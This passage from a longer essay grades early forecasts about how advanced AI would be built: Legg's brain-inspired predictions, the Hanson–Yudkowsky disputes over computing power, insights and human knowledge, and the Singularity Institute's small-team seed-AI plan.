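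They had also written in 2008 that nothing prevented an attempt to emulate an invertebrate. Eighteen years later, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposed the worm for "a first actual attempt". Emulation was still at that stage when AI agents could already do a day's programming, so Hanson was wrong about the order, as were the poll respondents who expected the first human-level machine to be an emulation. His penalty is small because he was only modestly confident. If he gave emulation a 55% chance of coming first, the outcome carried −log₂ 0.45 ≈ 1.15 bits of surprise, slightly more than the 1 bit for someone with no opinion.

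### What Legg borrowed from the brain

Legg was working at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London, when he published his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, in December 2009. In it, he described the brain as "a fairly sensible looking AGI design" (Legg, 2009). He added another forecast in December 2011. The grades below cover the form of AI each claim predicted, and lateness is noted separately.

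| Legg's claim | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, layered networks will fill the role of the cortex | 2019 | Held up, a little late |
| They will come from deep belief networks or similar methods | 2019 | Failed |
| Reinforcement learning will be an important part | – | Held up |
| Research on the cortex will be of little use to AI | 2014 or later | Held up |
| Cognitive science will be of little use to AI | – | Held up |
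| Graphics cards will speed up training | – | Held up |
| A computer will reach 10¹⁸ operations a second | 2020 | Partly held up |
| Computing power will no longer be the obstacle | – | Failed |
| One "proto-AGI" will have a range of learned abilities | 2019 | Held up, at least two years late |

The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, handles much of perception, language and planning. Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce "hierarchical temporal generative models" good enough to replace it, meaning networks with many layers that learn patterns over time and can produce new examples of them. A transformer trained to predict text fits this description closely. By his deadline at the end of 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs but was unreliable at almost everything else, so models that could plausibly fill the role came a few years late.

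Legg was wrong about the methods. Deep belief networks, which headed his list, learn one layer at a time, with each layer finding patterns in the output of the one below. Researchers largely gave them up within a few years, after finding that they could train all the layers together. The other methods he named, such as slow feature analysis, didn't become the basis of leading systems either. His broader description deserves credit because it excluded a good deal, including hand-coded knowledge and brain emulation. Its main gap is that it covered perception, action and reward but didn't say that the machine would learn most of what it knew from human writing.

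### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the technical name for training by trial and error. Legg expected the brain's version, called temporal difference learning, to be part of general AI. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects it whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than expected:

error = reward now + V(next situation) − V(present situation).

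(The full version counts later rewards for slightly less.) Suppose an animal hears a bell, which it values at 0.2, and then smells juice, which it values at 0.9. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the bell's value should rise. If the animal corrects a tenth of each error, the bell's value rises to 0.27. After enough repetitions, the bell alone predicts the juice. In the 1990s, neuroscientists including Legg's supervisor Peter Dayan had shown that cells releasing the chemical dopamine behave much as if they were signalling this error.

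Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general AI, but he took the brain's use of it as a good hint, though not proof, that a workable design could include it. He thought each such hint greatly narrowed the range of designs worth trying.

The hint was good, though a grader in 2020 might have disagreed because GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text. Developers later used reinforcement learning to make language models follow instructions, and then to improve their reasoning and their work as agents. Legg described a reward system underlying the cortex, whereas reinforcement learning in language models is mostly a stage of training that changes the same weights as text prediction did. Some developers also stopped estimating the value of each situation and instead compared the scores of several complete attempts.

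Legg was more doubtful about the cortex. He thought better wiring diagrams would not be very enlightening on their own, and that the people studying the cortex would not be "of much use to AGI efforts" for at least five years. An American research agency later tested nearly the opposite view through a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. From 2016 it funded a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, in the hope that the cortex's methods would improve machine learning. The map was a success for neuroscience, but language models had advanced without it by the time the researchers published it in 2025.

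### Computing power

Legg's hardware forecasts were the easiest to check. He observed that a PC with two good graphics cards could do about 10¹³ operations a second, and that such cards had sped up the training of deep belief networks around a hundredfold. In a comment he explained why this design had a future. As a rough rule, the energy a processor core uses rises with the square of its clock speed. Running 100 cores at a tenth of the speed therefore takes the same energy as running one at full speed (100 × (1/10)² = 1), but does ten times the work (100 × 1/10 = 10) if the job divides up well. Neurons are also slow and numerous. In 2012 Hinton's group trained its winning ImageNet network on two gaming cards. Because Legg was extending a published result, his forecast is better evidence of good judgment about which result mattered than of foresight.

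He also predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020. The record on the standard test was 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, and the American machine Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in May 2022. The record had been about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ when he wrote, so he predicted nearly 570-fold growth in a decade, and the actual growth was about 250-fold. People who had told him that exponential growth was about to end were much further off. His next prediction, 10²⁰ before 2030, can't be scored yet. The official record was still below 2 × 10¹⁸ in late 2025, although the largest AI data centres could already exceed 10²⁰ in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use.

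Legg concluded from these trends that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. He added that more power would help people search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones. His conclusion was still wrong. By 2025 the largest training runs took more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken the machine he predicted, running at 10¹⁸ operations per second, over three years.

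### The proto-AGI

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, language and control of movement, nearly all learned rather than programmed. It would also solve simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had trained systems for each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. In May 2022 Legg's company, DeepMind, presented Gato, a single transformer trained on 604 tasks. It could chat, describe pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. Gato couldn't process sound, so on a strict reading the forecast came true a few years later, when Google adapted its Gemini models to control robots. Those models could already handle text, images and sound.

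The delay matters less than the claim that one system would learn all these abilities, which people who believed in separately designed modules would not have expected. The delay may even have been avoidable, because the methods behind Gato mostly existed by 2019 and few people had tried to combine so many tasks. But Legg helped lead the company that built Gato, so he had some power to make his forecast come true, which is a reason for caution in crediting it.

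In a 2011 interview, Legg said a different sign that human-level AI was near would be a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and transfer its understanding from one game to another. DeepMind's 2015 Atari player learned 49 games from the screen, but it needed a separately trained network for each. Legg predicted the kind of learner better than what it would learn from. The models that became most useful at work learned from text first, and some of them were good programmers while still struggling with children's video games.

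### Was he too sure?

In his 2009 review, Legg also gave a 90% probability that roughly human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, objected in the comments that people with similar ability and knowledge disagreed with Legg, so such high confidence required a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AI design and the growth of computing together, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates. He conceded that they were quite likely a biased selection.

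Shulman then named a counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human learning at MIT and knew both AI and neuroscience well. According to Shulman, Tenenbaum disagreed "very strongly", above all with the 90%. The exchange doesn't include Tenenbaum's reasons. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," but doubted that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, would help much in building general AI. He found much of it speculative, "almost like philosophy rather than science". Legg did better on that narrower point than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, who ranked cognitive science first.

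Shulman's objection was still a good one, and Legg's numbers support it. A 90% range from 2018 to 2036, with the remaining 10% split evenly before and after it, implies a 95% chance of human-level AI by 2036. In the 2011 interview Legg gave only a 90% chance by 2050, even assuming no war or disaster interfered. He moved that far in two years while saying his forecast hadn't changed, so he did not have a firm basis for the narrower range.

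The outcome alone can't show whether Legg was overconfident, because an overconfident forecast can still come true. Suppose a sceptic had given a 30% chance to the window that Legg gave 90%. If human-level AI arrives inside it, the evidence favours Legg by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 to 1. A miss would therefore count against Legg more than a hit would count for him, so his confidence was reasonable only if he had strong grounds for it.

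### Why borrowing was easier than copying

Copying a brain works only if a suitable level of detail exists, microscopes can capture it, software can trace it, researchers can infer how each part behaves, and a computer can run the result. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of being met by some date, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If a theory of the cortex is wrong, engineers who are learning from the brain can try something else, whereas an error in tracing a brain can ruin the copy. Legg listed four methods that might fill the role of the cortex. If each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%. The 30% is invented, and real successes and failures are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates how having alternatives can help. All four methods disappointed, but Legg's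 forecast survived because another kind of layered network filled that role.

Engineers who borrow ideas from the brain can also check their progress every day by measuring whether a network recognises more pictures or predicts text better. Each improvement may earn money that pays for the next. An emulation of half a human brain would interest scientists, but it couldn't do half of a person's job. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, far fewer than a single large AI company employs.

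In 2008, Hanson could reasonably have replied that borrowing from the brain works only if somebody finds the right algorithm, while copying the brain avoids that risk because nobody has to understand intelligence. But he overestimated how much understanding the alternative would need. The people who train a large network don't write its weights, and they can't fully explain how the finished network works. Machine learning turned out to share emulation's great advantage, which was that its builders could get intelligence without understanding it.

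In a looser sense, developers did copy people, because language models imitate human writing. Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a model trained on one person's diary to explain why this isn't emulation. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was gone. Text was far easier to collect than brain data, and the difference between imitation and emulation didn't matter for most of the work that customers wanted from AI.

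## The Hanson-Yudkowsky dispute over data, algorithms and computing power

In 2008 Yudkowsky distrusted any plan to build AI without understanding intelligence. He listed five ways people convinced themselves they could do this. One was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. He conceded that two of the others, duplicating a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually. He did not concede this about the neural network plan, which came closest to what developers later did.

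Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much computing power, how many new insights, and how much existing human knowledge advanced AI would need. Readers often score the debate as a single contest between cleverness and brute force, but a forecaster could be right about one of these questions and wrong about another. For example, a Go-playing program of 2017 needed a great deal of computation but no human examples.

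### Computing power

Yudkowsky made his most exact statement in a blog comment in December 2008. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated in 1988 that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had set the requirement too high, and suspected that a mind roughly comparable to a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. He called this a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

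Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's billions of neurons working side by side were mostly a clumsy way to make up for their slowness, and that a well-designed program on a fast processor would need far less hardware. A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, so anything the brain does in one second has to fit into about a hundred consecutive steps, while a processor of the time could take two billion. In 2013 he still expected progress in AI to depend mostly on algorithms, though he couldn't rule out that some large agency would develop it on huge amounts of hardware.

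Hanson wrote in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to run old methods more vigorously. The 2012 ImageNet winner may be the best example. Hinton's group used gaming graphics cards to train a much larger version of a kind of network from the late 1980s.

We can check the desktop guess with some arithmetic. A good desktop processor of 2008 had four cores, each of which ran at about 2 GHz and could do eight calculations per cycle:

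4 × 8 × 2 billion = 64 billion operations per second.

Let us round this up to 10¹¹. The largest training runs of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ operations, so the desktop would need

10²⁶ / 10¹¹ = 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years.

A good graphics card would have cut this to about 3 million years.

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. A transformer does roughly two operations for each weight it uses to produce a token, so Kimi K2.5, which uses 32 billion weights at a time, needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. The old processor could do those in about a second. Memory would be the bigger obstacle. At half a byte each, the model's trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes, and a desktop of 2008 had perhaps 4 gigabytes. The desktop would have to read up to 16 gigabytes from its hard disk for every token, which takes 160 seconds at 100 megabytes a second.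 At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take nearly two days.

A model with about 4 billion weights would fit in the memory and run at a usable speed. By 2026, models of that size could hold a conversation and write short programs, though they were much weaker than the leading models. Yudkowsky's guess therefore looks much better as a claim about running an AI than as one about creating it.

Even so, small models often get their ability from large ones. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives an early example of distillation in which a small language model kept 97% of a larger model's ability for about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute needed to train the larger model first.

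Running AI also takes more computation than it used to. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and more reasoning often produces better answers. James Tillman of Forethought, a research organisation, wrote in November 2026 that some models keep improving even when given far more computation for a task than they used on any task in training. He imagines a company that uses 10²⁴ operations on a single important problem. The 2008 desktop would take more than 300,000 years to perform that many. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to use.

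Yudkowsky could answer that he was describing what a well-designed mind would need, and that developers use so much hardware because they don't know how to design one. He made a similar argument in 2021, when he blamed the heavy use of computation on researchers' limitations. Moravec's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second gives him some support. At that rate, 20 years of human learning would take roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of a large training run. If that is right, much better methods of learning must be possible. But the result depends on the estimate for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10¹⁸ operations a second for simulating firing neurons and their connections. At that rate, the same 20 years would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and training would no longer look wasteful by comparison.

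Yudkowsky deserves credit for a related remark. He wrote in 2008 that with a stupid algorithm, multiplying the computing power many times over improves the results only a little. Language models behave rather like this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers of various sizes and measured how far their predictions fell short of the best possible. The shortfall shrank roughly as C^(−0.093), where C is the training compute. Ten times the computation therefore leaves

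10^(−0.093) ≈ 81%

of the shortfall, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.093) ≈ 1,700 times the computation. By Yudkowsky's standard this is a stupid algorithm. He didn't foresee that developers would pay for such increases again and again, or that modest reductions in error would bring such large gains in ability.

As a forecast of what it would take to build advanced AI, Hanson's claim held up and Yudkowsky's failed. Yudkowsky's penalty is moderate because he hedged. If one of his followers had given a 30% chance that AI would arrive through enormous amounts of hardware, and a follower of Hanson had given 90%, the outcome would favour Hanson by 3 to 1. It is still unknown whether a program running on a 2008 desktop could match a person, though nobody has come close to writing one.

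### Ten insights or many small ones

At the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights to reach human-level AI, each as big as computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on how a machine can reason about causes. When Hanson asked how many architectural insights would let one machine outcompete the world, Yudkowsky said it might take just one or two.

Hanson thought that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. When he looked at AI research, he saw people rearranging the same few architectural ideas. He also did a sum. Twenty deep insights, each of which made a system twice as effective, would improve it by a factor of

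2²⁰ ≈ 1 million,

and he thought even this would fall far short of letting one project overtake everybody else.

Researchers have since measured something close to what the two men were arguing about. They ask how much less computation a newer method needs to do as well as an older one, and they call a method that needs half as much a twofold gain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* drew on hundreds of models. On its estimates, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computation in large training runs grew about ten-million-fold. Because such gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

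log 22,000 / (log 22,000 + log 10,000,000) = 4.3 / 11.3 ≈ 38%.

Better methods supplied a little over a third of the combined gain. Epoch AI's own analysis, which divided the credit differently, attributed 5% to 40% of the gain to new algorithms and the rest to computation and data. This supports Hanson on computing power, but it doesn't show whether the better methods came from a few large insights or many small ones.

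To find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer, swapped its newer features for older ones and measured the effect of each change. The features included the order in which the network rescales its numbers, the way it represents word positions and the rule for adjusting the weights. Most gave less than a twofold improvement. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together with the gain from the transformer design itself predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older network, while the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for what they didn't test, such as better data, still left the total below 100, and most of the 22,000-fold gain remained unexplained.

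They found much of it by training both kinds of network at different scales. The older network was an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to the size of training runs in 2017 gave a ratio of about 77, and by 2023 the ratio between LSTMs and early transformers was 352.

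An invented example shows how one idea can become more valuable without anybody improving it. Suppose the shortfall shrinks as C^(−0.10) for a new design and as C^(−0.08) for an old one, and that the two do equally well at some small amount of computation, C₀. To match the new design at a larger amount C, the old one needs an amount C′ for which

(C′/C₀)^0.08 = (C/C₀)^0.10, and therefore C′/C = (C/C₀)^0.25.

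At C₀ this ratio is 1. With 10,000 times more computation it is 10, and with 100 million times more it is 100.

Transformers may pull ahead in this way because they make better use of earlier text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted the first words of a passage about as well as transformers did, but their predictions stopped improving after about a hundred tokens, while those of transformers kept improving with more context. A small model still learning common phrases gains little from looking far back, but a large model has already learned them, and many of its remaining mistakes depend on something several paragraphs earlier.

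The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computation between network size and training text. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large network on a little text or a smaller network on more. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended putting most of any increase into the size of the network. With a hundred times more computation, their rule gave about 29 times as many weights and 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind found that the two should grow together, so that each would increase tenfold. The rules nearly agree for small models and diverge for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023.

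Everything else they counted came to a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale make up

log (352 × 3.7) / log 3,360 ≈ 88%

of this total. At first sight that is a victory for Yudkowsky. The transformer alone was worth more than eight of Hanson's doublings, while the many small improvements together hardly mattered.

Yet most of the transformer's advantage appears only with an amount of computation that Yudkowsky thought unnecessary. If someone had had the design in 2008, a desktop running continuously for a month would have supplied about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is not far beyond the largest LSTM experiments in this study, where the measured advantage was around thirtyfold. A gain of that size would have been a respectable discovery, but GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly a million times as many as the desktop could have supplied.

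The 88% is also uncertain, because the experiments were small and Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their trends more than ten-thousand-fold to reach the training runs of 2023. Epoch AI's Ho calls this extrapolation heroic, and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The two large changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues altered the difference between the trends by a quarter in either direction. But their measure leaves out much of the work that Hanson had in mind. Some small changes save little computation but stop a long training run from failing, and others let thousands of chips work on one network. Without hundreds of such improvements, nobody could have used the transformer at the scale where it works best. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as the result of many small advances over GPT-3.

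### Better data counted as better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that what people call algorithmic progress consists largely of better training data. If he is right, much of that progress came from neither large insights nor small ones. Early language models learned from raw web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture of subjects and add text that other models have written for training. Millidge said he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence.

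In their September 2026 experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han compared training methods ranging from GPT-2's to those of a recent open model, and datasets ranging from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a far larger and better filtered one from 2025. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, but they warned against the naive conclusion that the work on models had mattered much less.

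This result is fairly consistent with that of Gundlach and colleagues, even though they gave most of the credit to an architecture, the transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the switch that mattered most. Both studies suggest that design changes since then have saved little computation. Progress in data also fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, because a good training set results from thousands of small decisions about what to keep.

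Estimates of the overall pace of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three of them agree closely: the required computation halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three- to fourfold a year. Others are much higher, including the one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI.

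| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Network designs and training recipes, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8× | Training on text prediction |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training, including better data and trial and error |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | The cheapest training run that reaches a given level |

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain his own figure of a tenfold gain per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between them, yet their designs are not very different.

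The choice of starting point can also change the answer completely. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The models are the same in both cases, and the apparent progress comes from adding computation to a design that uses it better than an LSTM does. For the same reason, credit can't be divided exactly between algorithms and computing power.

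The insights are no easier to count. A fair list since 2011 might include the transformer, training on text prediction at very large scale, training on human judgments of answers, and trial-and-error training for long reasoning. Others might drop some of these as old ideas or add several more, but the number would still be closer to ten than to a thousand. Yudkowsky expected insights into the nature of intelligence, like Pearl's insights into causality, but these were mostly discoveries about which methods work. His claim and Hanson's both partly held up. The small improvements Hanson emphasized were indispensable, but he underestimated the importance of architecture.

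Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the outcome more closely than either Hanson or Yudkowsky. In November 2016 he argued that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He imagined a large neural network with simple additions such as memory and attention, trained by imitating people and by reinforcement learning. The leading systems of 2026 fit this description well. But Christiano offered it as a possibility that safety researchers should plan for, and he wrote after four years of rapid success with neural networks. It is not yet known whether such methods can reach human level, though the evidence that they can is far stronger than it was in 2016.

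Some well-placed people expect big ideas to matter again. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the ImageNet winner and co-founded OpenAI, describes an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from then until 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He thinks another age of research began around 2026. If human-level AI depends on discoveries from that age, Yudkowsky's guess of ten will look better.

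### Human knowledge

Hanson believed that the human mind is powerful mainly because it contains so much. He compared it to New York. Someone could build a city in the desert with better roads, pipes and subways, but few people would move there, because New York's advantage lies in its millions of people doing particular things. He thought that a machine likewise needed a vast stock of facts, routines and strategies, and that a better architecture would add little. In his view, a newly built AI would stay far behind humanity "unless there's some way it can inherit what we have".

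Yudkowsky answered by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost the same parts as ours, he argued, and chimpanzees know things we don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but this knowledge doesn't make them better than us at any science. A small difference in architecture had let humans acquire everything else for themselves, and he expected the right AI to do the same. Hanson replied that the ability to pass on knowledge set humans apart. If a few people with slightly better brains started again in a forest, he said, the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have everything our ancestors built up.

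Other researchers were already making a practical case for content. In 2009 Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all at Google, published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Computers had become fairly good at speech recognition and translation, even though these are harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. The three researchers attributed this to the transcripts and translations that people produce every day for their own purposes, which give programs plenty of examples to learn from. They found that simple methods with a great deal of data beat elaborate methods with less, and advised researchers to use unlabelled text because there is so much more of it. Hanson cited Norvig's views on data in 2011.

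Their main claim held up very well, and they made it three years before neural networks succeeded. They were less accurate about the method. The simple programs they favoured mostly stored how often short phrases occur, and such programs can do little with a new sentence. Neural networks use the same plentiful text but can also handle phrases that do not appear in it.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky came in October 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had studied human games before it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and played against itself. It learned by repeating a short cycle:

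1. A neural network looks at the board, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses these guesses to explore 1,600 continuations before it moves, which leads to a better choice than the network's first impression.
3. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to agree more closely with the choices that came out of the search, and with the actual winner.
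4. The improved network guides the next search better.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but it played worse.

Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the program had improved by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and that this looked much more like his view than Hanson's. Hanson considered it weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a tool for one narrow task could improve quickly without much content.

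Hanson had the better of this exchange. Go has exact rules that a computer can apply millions of times a day, and every game produces a winner without anybody having to judge it. The program needed a lot of such practice. In those three days it played about 4.9 million games, and at some 200 moves a game this comes to

4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion

explored continuations. A full-length version of the training took more than 10²³ operations by outside estimates, which would have kept a 2008 desktop busy for over 30,000 years. So the strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of human knowledge is also evidence against his view of computing power. When DeepMind turned to StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see most of the map, it went back to starting from human games.

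Language models inherited human knowledge in almost the way Hanson had said a machine must. They learned from trillions of words of human writing, including textbooks, arguments and computer programs. Hanson had not described this route, and his hopes for Cyc show that he thought neatly organised knowledge would be easier to use than ordinary text. But he was right that general ability would need a huge stock of human content, and GPT-3 would have greatly surprised anyone who had expected a clever design to rediscover it all.

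Trial-and-error training has since made the dispute harder to judge. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a language model on problems whose answers a computer could check, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. During this training the model began to reason at length and check its steps, which improved its results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that such reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on this later stage of training, using a smaller model. By 2026 models were proving theorems that did not appear in any textbook.

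This is partly what Yudkowsky had in mind, since the new skill comes from practice. But the practice works only because the model has read so much first. Trial and error can reinforce a success only if one occurs. In Go even two random players produce a winner. A language model with random weights that had to hit on one particular answer of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, would have a chance of

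1 / 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰⁰

per attempt. Allowing for many correct answers doesn't help much. A model that has read human mathematics gets some problems right from the start, and training can build on those.

People also create the exercises that AI models practice on. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build these exercises to teach skills such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. Somebody who knows the job has to design each exercise and decide what counts as success. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) adds that it isn't clear whether AI has become much better at learning from few examples. He thinks developers have mostly given it wider and better data. If he is right, human content has become more important since 2020, and some of it now takes the form of tasks and scoring rules.

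Hanson's claim about content held up for the systems of 2026. Yudkowsky's rival claim held for Go but not for general AI. It could still prove right there, because each generation of models can produce more of the next generation's training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data will slow very rapid progress without stopping it, which would be a mixed result for both men.

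### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, addressed such disputes in his well-known 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He described a pattern that had recurred over 70 years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress slows, and a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes theirs. Sutton argued that search, which explores possible actions, and learning can both keep using more computation almost without limit.

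The essay came too late to count as one of the forecasts here, and Sutton chose examples that suited him. But his view of computing power matches Hanson's. He also thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex and wanted researchers to build only the methods that can discover those contents, which contradicts Yudkowsky's hope that researchers would first understand intelligence and then program it. On human knowledge, Sutton's view is closer to Yudkowsky's, since AlphaGo Zero is the kind of success he had in mind.

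Many people now cite the essay as a prediction of large language models, but Sutton is less sure. He told Patel in 2025 that such models use enormous computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of his lesson. Trial-and-error training has moved some way in that direction, but in 2026 it still started with a model trained on human writing.

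## The small-team forecast, and who built advanced AI instead

If advanced AI needs only a few deep insights and an ordinary computer, a small group that finds those insights can build it with little money, but if it needs vast amounts of computation and text, only rich organisations can try. Yudkowsky's views on algorithms and hardware therefore implied a forecast about who would build it, and he spent years trying to make that forecast come true.

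### The Singularity Institute's plan

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006, it stated on its tax forms that its main purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would be good for people. The founders called a self-improving program like this a seed AI. In the announcement reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the Institute said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI itself.

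Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, first proposed an open-source project with an AI industry growing up around it. He wanted the project finished by 2010, or preferably 2005. He later added a note that dropped the open-source plan in favour of a private research team, which he thought would need fewer resources. In 2001 he gave his reasons on a mailing list. Volunteers can write a part of a program if it has clear boundaries, because they don't have to understand the rest. He thought the core of a mind had few such parts, so everyone on the team would need a deep understanding of the whole.

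By that argument, the project needed a few exceptional people. According to a recruitment page from about 2005, quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), a better theory of AI would let the project "get by with fewer people", but they would have to be brilliant.

The Institute's budget was correspondingly small. In the winter of 2005–06 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000, and the drive raised $200,000. *Singularity Institute* (2011) lists the stated uses, which included more full-time staff, one more research fellow and a conference at Stanford called the Singularity Summit. The Institute was thus raising money for people who might work towards a seed AI, and the list did not include computers. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 matching drive.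 *SIAI*, an examination of the Institute's finances, put its main donations for 2007 at $323,000.

The Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that a project to build Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but the Institute never started one. *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) still discussed recruiting enough top mathematicians to launch a team. In 2013 the Institute, by then called MIRI, turned to the mathematics of making such an AI safe.

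Yudkowsky described the expected course of events most clearly in his 2011 debate with Hanson:

1. A programming team much like the small AI projects of the time finds some new deep insights.
2. It combines them with what other scientists have published.
3. It works in private until its program is smart enough to reprogram itself.
4. The program then makes the remaining improvements.

Yudkowsky called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. The team would need little capital because, in the last step, the program would do the work of the thousands of engineers a company normally pays to turn a good idea into a powerful product. When someone in the audience asked whether the team would publish partial results, he answered that the Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

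Hanson compared the scenario to the story of Captain Nemo, who invents an entire submarine technology on an island with a few companions. He said it made wonderful fiction but that nothing like it happens in reality. He was still glad that someone was working on the possibility, and disputed only how likely it was.

### Four other candidates

Goertzel preferred the open-source route that Yudkowsky had abandoned. He nevertheless became the Institute's director of research in 2007, and a grant from the Institute helped to launch OpenCog in 2008, along with software donated by his company Novamente. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. The Institute then lost interest, and Goertzel left the post in 2010.

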